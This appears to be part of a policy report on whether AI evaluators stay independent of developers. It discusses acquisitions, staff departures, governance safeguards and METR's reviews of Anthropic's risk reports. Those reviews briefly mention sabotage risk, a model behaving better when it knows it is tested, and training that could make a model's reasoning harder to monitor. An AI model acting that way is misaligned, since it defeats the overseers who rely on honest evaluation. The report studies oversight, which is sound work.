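A developer can end an evaluator's independence by buying the evaluator. The buyer then controls the budget and staff, and rival developers have good reason to stop sharing secrets with the evaluator. Venture capital makes an acquisition more likely, because investors eventually need to sell their shares and a large AI company can often pay the most.

Promptfoo makes a tool that attacks AI applications to find their weaknesses. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) reports that the company was earlier valued at $119 million, after a funding round backed by Insight Partners and Andreessen Horowitz. Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in Arena.

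OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo in March 2026 and said it would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for AI coworkers (OpenAI, 2026). Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that the tool would remain open source and that they would keep serving existing customers. They said those customers included teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500.

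So far the outside work has continued. In June, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was closing its own Evals product and sent users to Promptfoo, which was still open source. Promptfoo still works with models from Anthropic, Google and others. Trust remains a problem, however. Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* suggests that companies using several developers' models may now prefer a neutral supplier.

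Promptfoo's customers run the tests themselves and can inspect the code, so they don't have to take OpenAI's word for the results. If OpenAI bought an organization like METR, whose readers can't repeat its tests, the loss of independence would matter much more.

Nvidia, which supplies chips to most AI developers, agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. More than 200,000 companies use the site to find, evaluate and run AI models. Nvidia has released more than 500 models there, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for 12.93 bln USD* (2026), so it would be buying a platform on which it competes.

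In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every model builder and wouldn't require Nvidia's chips (Huang, 2026). He also said that Nvidia could help improve model evaluation on the platform. The site could keep hosting rivals' models and still compare them unfairly with Nvidia's own, so outsiders should watch who chooses the tests and which results appear first.

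Before a sale, the clearest signs that an evaluator may become dependent again are that a developer is among its investors or largest customers and that no rule limits who may buy it. After a sale, a useful check is whether the evaluator still tests the buyer's models and publishes bad results.

### Staff departures: Mechanize

An evaluator can stay formally independent while its staff leave to work for AI developers. Benchmarks and training environments both consist largely of a task, a place to do it, and a way to grade the result, so developers can use what evaluators build to improve a model as well as measure it. Someone who learned to build good tests at a charity can therefore sell that skill to developers, probably for much more money.

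In April 2025, three Epoch AI staff members, including co-founder Tamay Besiroglu, left to start Mechanize. Three months earlier, Besiroglu had apologized for Epoch's silence about OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data with the goal of automating all work. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) describes the reaction to this goal.

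Some critics feared that the company would speed up AI development, and others worried that it would hurt Epoch's reputation. Arab Times' *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI* (2025) reports that an Epoch director responded with "Yay just what I wanted for my bday".

The founders were also accused, more seriously, of using philanthropic money at Epoch to develop a startup idea. One person who made this accusation in an online discussion conceded, when challenged, that it was too strong to say the founders had definitely built Mechanize while Epoch employed them. Besiroglu and his co-founder Erdil had worked at Epoch while Open Philanthropy was its main funder, but that isn't evidence that Open Philanthropy chose to fund Mechanize.

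Readers of an evaluator's research want to know whether its staff chose their projects to inform the public or to prepare for a business. Mechanize's founders have argued that full automation will come no matter who builds it, but even if they are right, that doesn't resolve this worry about Epoch.

Epoch seems to have survived the departure well. It kept growing and kept its largest donor. But it had spun out of Rethink Priorities only months before the three people left, and a smaller spin-out might not have coped with losing a co-founder so soon.

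Outsiders usually learn of a case like this only when the new company launches. They might notice earlier signs, such as senior staff advising or investing in startups, or research shifting toward things developers would buy. An evaluator could help by publishing where its senior staff go when they leave.

### Protections and how they fared

An evaluator can make binding commitments in advance to guard against some of these changes. The table below compares the usual methods with what happened in the four cases.

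| Protection | How it works | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Charter lock | The organization's charter forbids certain changes, or requires an outside body to agree to them. | No lock played a visible part. Arena made its promises in blog posts and policies, and weakened the one on data. |
| Golden share | A trusted body holds a special share that can veto a sale or a change of purpose. | UL's nonprofit has something stronger, extra votes on almost everything. This has held, but it expires. |
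| Separate boards | Different directors oversee the research and the commercial work. | UL kept research and standards in separate nonprofits, but one of them owns most of the testing company. |
| Limits on sales to evaluated companies | The evaluator refuses their business or caps each company's share of its income. | Arena's policy has no limit, and it sells to companies it ranks. |
| Sunset review | An outsider reviews the evaluator's independence on a fixed date, and a permission ends unless it passes. | None of the four had a known review of this kind. |
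| Open-source license | Anyone may keep using and changing the published code. | Promptfoo's code remained open after OpenAI agreed to buy the company. |

The protections that held best were the ones the evaluator couldn't easily take back. UL Solutions can't cancel votes that belong to its parent, and OpenAI can't recall copies of Promptfoo that people have already downloaded. Arena could rewrite its promise about data because it had made the promise to the public in general, and nobody had a right to enforce it.

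A new spin-out should put its most important promises in its charter before it takes outside investment. If it is a company, it could give a golden share to a charity whose directors own no shares in AI companies. The share should carry a veto over any sale to a developer or a major supplier, and over any change that weakens the evaluator's publication rules. The veto would probably lower the price investors would pay, since it rules out some of the richest buyers. An investor who refuses the veto may well have been counting on such a sale.

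A limit on sales is harder to adopt once the evaluator relies on the income to pay staff. A reasonable limit would be 15% of income from any one developer, the threshold accountants use for a single client. An evaluator that also sells products, such as Apollo Research, should count those sales toward the limit.

None of these protections would have kept the three founders of Mechanize at Epoch, and an evaluator shouldn't try to stop staff from leaving. It can keep ownership of unpublished tests, enforce confidentiality agreements with former staff, and require anyone planning a related business to say so early and move off the relevant work. These measures would at least make it harder to use a charity's projects to prepare a private company.

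A sunset review should make permissions expire by default, whereas UL's arrangement lets the protection expire by default. For example, a spin-out's charter could allow it to sell to developers for three years, after which the permission would lapse unless an outside reviewer had examined its accounts, its policy changes and a sample of its reports. The evaluator would then have to show that the sales were safe to continue, rather than critics having to show that they weren't.

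## Whether separation makes evaluations more accurate and more trusted

Charter locks, staff rules and separate boards all burden an evaluator, so they are worthwhile only if they make its findings more accurate or more trusted. An evaluator can gain one without the other. Space Technology Laboratories seems to have given the Air Force good advice, but the missile contractors still didn't trust it.

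To test whether separation improves accuracy, researchers would need separated and unseparated evaluators to answer the same question with the same access, and a way to check who was right. This is feasible when evaluators measure smoke from a chimney but very hard when they estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose a developer puts the risk over the next six months at 0.1% and an outside evaluator puts it at 1%. If no catastrophe happens, researchers would learn little about which estimate was better, because the two gave that outcome a 99.9% and a 99% chance.

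Trust is easier to measure than accuracy. Researchers could show people the same finding attributed to different evaluators, such as OpenAI's own safety team, METR or a government institute, and ask how much they believe it.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, the plants with the most potential to pollute had to hire an outside firm to audit them. Each plant chose its auditor and paid it directly. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They picked 233 of 473 plants at random for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the reform:

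- The plant no longer chose its auditor, who came by random assignment.
- A central pool paid every auditor a flat fee.
- Technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Audits under the old system were largely unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%, and a suspicious number of their readings fell just under the limit. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and most of the drop came from the worst polluters.

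Every auditor in this experiment was already a separate firm that no plant owned, so legal separation hadn't made them honest. Firms that worked in both groups reported more truthfully under the new rules. The experiment can't show which rule mattered most, because the plants in the reformed system got all of them together.

AI developers choose their evaluators, much as Gujarat's plants chose their auditors. The comparison is a bit unfair to METR in other ways, because METR takes no fees from developers and publishes under its own name, while the Gujarat auditors depended on fees and had little public reputation to lose. Random assignment would also be awkward with only a handful of qualified evaluators.

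Repeat checks look easier to copy. A second team could rerun a random tenth of an evaluator's tests and publish any differences. But this wouldn't work for arguments that a risk is low, which can't be rerun and are a growing part of the work. Gujarat's regulator could also shut a plant down, a power that most readers of an AI evaluator's reports lack and that probably helps explain why honest audits led to less pollution.

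### Moody's after its spin-off

Moody's grades how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. It belonged to Dun & Bradstreet, a business information company, until 2000, when it became a separate, publicly traded company. In *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?*, Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2014) compared its ratings before and after the split with those of its main rival, Standard & Poor's (S&P), which stayed inside the publisher McGraw-Hill.

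S&P served as the control, because anything that affected the whole bond market should have moved both agencies' ratings. As a hypothetical example, if Moody's had on average rated bonds half a step lower than S&P before 2000 and the same as S&P afterwards, the estimated effect of the spin-off would be half a step in the borrowers' favor.

Moody's did become more generous relative to S&P. The shift was larger for big borrowers and for structured finance (securities made from bundles of loans), where a single client could bring in a lot of business. There was little sign that the higher ratings were more informative. *Large Shareholders and Credit Ratings* (2017), a later paper by the same researchers, found that Moody's also gave more favorable ratings to companies in which its two largest shareholders had invested.

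Borrowers paid both agencies before and after 2000, so the comparison isolates the change in ownership reasonably well. But it covers only one spin-off, and Moody's ratings could have diverged from S&P's around that time for another reason. Moody's also already had public shareholders through Dun & Bradstreet. After the spin-off, though, its shareholders owned a company that did little besides ratings, so losing a client hurt them more.

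The finding should worry anyone who relies on Apollo Research or Arena, since both now have investors. It applies much less to METR or Epoch AI, which have no shareholders. Neither the Gujarat case nor the Moody's case involved a team leaving a parent that made the product being tested, the situation where separation ought to help most.

### METR and Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports on its own models are the fullest public record in AI of an outside evaluator checking a developer's conclusions.

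Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on automated research and development, which covers the danger of AI doing AI research. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk "low", but less confidently than before, partly because its models had become too capable for its best tests.

Anthropic's safety policy also sets an early-warning threshold for this danger. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI's contribution is a plausible cause, as opposed to something like extra computing power. Anthropic had updated this threshold since its previous Risk Report, so it was judging itself by a standard it had recently changed.

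METR read a private version of Anthropic's Risk Report while studying research speed at the company. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic was right that the models it had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97,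 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The problem was that Anthropic gave the public a firmer answer than it gave METR. Anthropic's staff had already written privately that they might be over the threshold. METR hadn't caught an error in Anthropic's number, because no one can measure research speed well enough to tell 1.97 from 2. METR's own estimate a few months later had a margin of error far wider than that difference.

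This case is therefore a better example of candor than of accuracy. A team inside Anthropic could easily have calculated 1.97, but would have found it much harder to publish a criticism of the company's wording. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting the criticism be published, since it had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review. However, the criticism came nearly three months after the report, which is slow for an early warning.

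Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the study or see the unredacted version. Writing in a personal capacity, she went further than her colleagues and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic first told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended stock-market filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on the overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than its observations of current ones. An expectation is enough under the policy, so Anthropic could accept that it had reached the threshold without accepting METR's point about July.

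### The earlier reviews

METR had been more critical of Anthropic earlier in the year. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. It based this partly on a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR objected that the survey was small, that its questions were too coarse, and that people answer such surveys unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

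METR concluded that the evidence was inadequate and that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on it alone. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion only because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated research in a key field.

Anthropic had also written a report on sabotage, the risk that Opus 4.6 might act against its developer's wishes and help cause a catastrophe. METR (2026) agreed that this risk was "very low but not negligible". But it thought Anthropic's alignment tests might have missed problems, because a model that knows it is being tested may behave better. METR knew of some minor misbehavior that the tests hadn't caught. It was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

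The series began with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR also agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in that review. Its questions led Anthropic to notice a miscommunication among its staff about training methods that might make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. This is probably the clearest case in the series of an outsider improving what a developer knew. But METR admitted that it had taken many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and that a developer determined to game the review could have done so.

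| Anthropic's report | Anthropic's conclusion | Did METR agree? | METR's main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (2025) | Risk very low but not negligible | Yes | It had to trust many of Anthropic's answers |
| Sabotage, Claude Opus 4.6 (early 2026) | Risk very low but not negligible | Yes | Alignment tests may miss bad behavior |
| Automated research (February 2026) | Risk very low | Yes, because of other evidence | Anthropic's evidence was inadequate |
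| Automated research (August 2026) | Risk low, speed-up below 2 | Yes on risk | Anthropic had plausibly crossed its warning threshold |

In these four reviews, METR has therefore never publicly said that Anthropic was wrong about the risk of catastrophe. This could be a sign of leniency, but it's also what an honest reviewer would write if the risk really was low. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have called the February evidence inadequate.

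Other published disagreements between spun-out evaluators and developers are less informative. Epoch AI's score for OpenAI's o3 was far below OpenAI's own, but both the model and the problem set had changed between the two tests. LMArena publicly criticized Meta for submitting a customized version of Llama 4, after outsiders had noticed a problem.

### Why this record can't show the effect of separation

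METR wrote all of these reviews after it left the Alignment Research Center. Its predecessor reviewed nothing similar, and when it evaluated GPT-4, it studied a different question with fewer staff and much less access. Those differences could easily explain any improvement since then. The Center also had no stake in the results, so there's little reason to expect that leaving it made METR's findings more accurate.

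The developer also decides who reviews it. Anthropic chose METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face, which Nvidia has agreed to buy. A company that expects a bad review can choose not to ask for one, so the companies with the most to hide may never be reviewed. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists eleven reports from September 2024 to November 2025. It marks eight as partnerships with the developer and three as having no company involvement. All three covered Chinese models that anyone can download, from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team.

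Anthropic does have a way to take this choice away from its managers. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, can request an outside review of a Risk Report. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust hadn't requested one for the August report, and he recommends that it do so next time. A reviewer picked by the Trust would be a bit more like Gujarat's randomly assigned auditors, though the Trust is still part of Anthropic's governance.

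The developer could also use its rights over the text to hide disagreements. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. But if Anthropic had used its veto, the public would not have seen the review. METR expects different terms in future.

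Anthropic has even more say over the shorter summaries that METR writes for Anthropic's system cards, the documents that accompany new models. In September 2026, METR drafted its summary on Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic could edit it, and METR then approved the final text. METR (2026) also warned that this evaluation wasn't meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. These summaries are better read as joint statements, and the lack of open disagreement in them doesn't show that the two sides agreed.

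There is also no internal verdict to compare with METR's. The private August report comes closest, but its writers may have known that outsiders would read it, and METR used its figures to reach its own view. Some agreement between the two is therefore to be expected.

A proper comparison would need several groups to answer the same questions from the same files without seeing one another's answers. The groups could be a developer's internal team, an outside evaluator and a government institute. The questions should have answers that become clear within a year, such as whether a model will pass a certain test or whether staff will find a particular kind of misbehavior after release.

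Researchers would also need about 120 unrelated questions per evaluator to have a good chance of telling one who is right 85% of the time from one who is right 70% of the time. METR's handful of reviews would be far too small a sample, even if someone could grade them. Several evaluators and developers together could reach that number in a couple of years, at little cost compared with what they already spend.

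### Who believes outside evaluators

No published experiment seems to have compared how much people trust the same AI safety finding when it is attributed to different evaluators. Polls on support for independent testing don't measure this, because someone can like the idea and still distrust an independent evaluator such as METR.

Medicine has a good example of the missing experiment. For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent 503 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, and 269 replied. The trials varied in how rigorous they were and who had funded them. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a drug company had funded the trial as when the government's National Institutes of Health had. Doctors marked down industry-funded trials even when they were rigorous.

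Readers would probably treat AI evaluations similarly, which suggests that evaluators gain some trust by refusing developers' fees. It also suggests that readers might doubt an evaluation paid for by a developer, however good its methods. But the study was about who paid, so it can't show whether readers care that an evaluator has left its parent organization.

#### Officials and companies

In 2026, some White House officials and AI executives complained that the existing evaluation groups are too close to the top AI companies. Spinning an evaluation team out of its parent organization doesn't end the ties they objected to.

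The alternatives aren't obviously more independent. Curi reports that the White House favored letting the industry find ways to police itself. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese AI companies review each other's models. A rival would be motivated to find faults but also to exaggerate them, and few companies would let a rival see their secrets.

Others distrust the testers less than they distrust the tests or the whole arrangement. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defense contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations look only at performance and leave out things like how often a model writes insecure code. Booz Allen also evaluates AI systems for clients, so he was criticizing his competitors. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, welcomed the companies' new openness but thought it wasn't enough because it depends on their goodwill.

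#### The comparison with bank supervisors

When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators in September 2026, he cited as a precedent the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges thinks this comparison is badly misleading. A bank supervisor works for the government and can't be removed by the bank, but Anthropic could end METR's access whenever it liked.

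Gyges is right about authority, and an evaluator that lets people compare it to a regulator gains trust it hasn't earned. He is less convincing when he argues that METR has too few people to check, or even record, what a company with thousands of employees is doing. That's true if METR's job is to watch everything, but it needed only a small team to study research speed at Anthropic because it was trying to answer one question.

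Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut its tie to Coefficient Giving, its former parent's funder. Leaving a parent may win an evaluator a small concession from a determined critic, but it didn't change Gyges's verdict. He mainly objects to METR's friendships, its free tokens and Anthropic's power to end its access, all of which would be the same if METR were still part of the Center.

#### Belief without the evidence

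METR had to publish its assessment of research speed at Anthropic without most of its best evidence, so readers had to decide whether to take METR's word. Their response is therefore a rough natural test of trust.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that many people accepted METR's assessment and came to expect powerful AI sooner (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). Mowshowitz inferred that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. He had expected the result, though, so it was easy for him to believe. He was surprised that METR's team hadn't expected much acceleration.

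The evaluators' change of mind during the study should make the finding more credible, since it makes them less likely to have started with the answer. It also helped that Anthropic, the developer, didn't dispute the result. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. We don't know how many readers would have sided with METR if Anthropic had disputed the finding and withheld the evidence.

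### Whether outside evaluations crowd out law

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence think that outside evaluations do harm even when they are accurate. They argue that an evaluation makes people safer only if someone has to act on a bad result, and no law has yet forced a company to hold back a model because of one. When Apollo Research published an explanation of how its work would help, it assumed that regulations would require both outside audits and action on worrying findings. The campaigners think evaluators have developed evaluations for a regulatory system that doesn't exist.

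They also claim that evaluations make the missing laws less likely, because testing draws money and talented people who could be pressing for regulation, and because politicians feel less need to act when they see outsiders checking the models. They say evaluators also shift the burden of proof, since a company can carry on until someone shows that its model is dangerous, when it should have to show that the model is safe. The UK's AI Security Institute says that its own tests can't establish that a system is safe.

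#### Replies

One reply is that the campaigners have the law wrong. California, New York and the European Union all have rules for frontier developers, and people who work on evaluations say their work helped get such rules passed. But this is only a partial answer, because none of these rules gives an outside evaluator the power to stop a release.

A better reply is that a legislature can't sensibly require a test that nobody knows how to run, or require companies to hire evaluators who don't exist. If working evaluators already exist, lawmakers only have to require companies to use them. They could create a powerful agency first and let it invent the tests, but that takes more political will and could easily produce a slow bureaucracy that achieves little.

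Defenders of evaluations reply that the burden of proof already lies with the public. In most countries a new product is legal until lawmakers decide otherwise, and they usually want evidence first. American drug companies didn't have to show that a new drug was safe before selling it until 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed more than 100 people. They didn't have to show that it worked until 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. But this history also supports the campaigners, because the law changed only after people had died, and those who fear human extinction can't wait for a disaster to provide the evidence.

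The argument about money seems the weakest part. A foundation that stopped paying for evaluations might well fund other technical research instead, and someone who is good at testing models may be a poor lobbyist.

#### Evidence from environmental policy

The evidence is better for the claim that voluntary measures reduce support for legislation. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments with American voters, environmental activists and government officials. Hearing that companies had adopted a modest voluntary program made all three groups less likely to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

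This should worry evaluators, because the AI Evaluator Forum has called on all frontier companies to embed outside teams. If they all agree, lawmakers may conclude that the problem is already being handled. However, the experiments measured opinions about pollution, not whether any law failed to pass. A pollution program is also meant to reduce the harm itself, while an evaluation can make a problem look worse.

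Events in 2026 fit both views. The White House preferred self-policing, and companies and officials were choosing evaluators while they waited for legislation. That pattern is consistent with private evaluators crowding out government action, though Washington might have done just as little if METR had never existed. METR's assessment also gave people a new reason to demand such action. In response to it, Mowshowitz urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full version.

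The effect of separation may depend a lot on what evaluators tell people. In *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein found that offering people a mild green energy policy reduced their support for a carbon tax. The drop disappeared when the researchers explained how little the mild policy would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. An evaluator could adapt the first part of this remedy by opening every report with a statement of what it couldn't check, who could have stopped publication, and whether the developer has to act on the findings.
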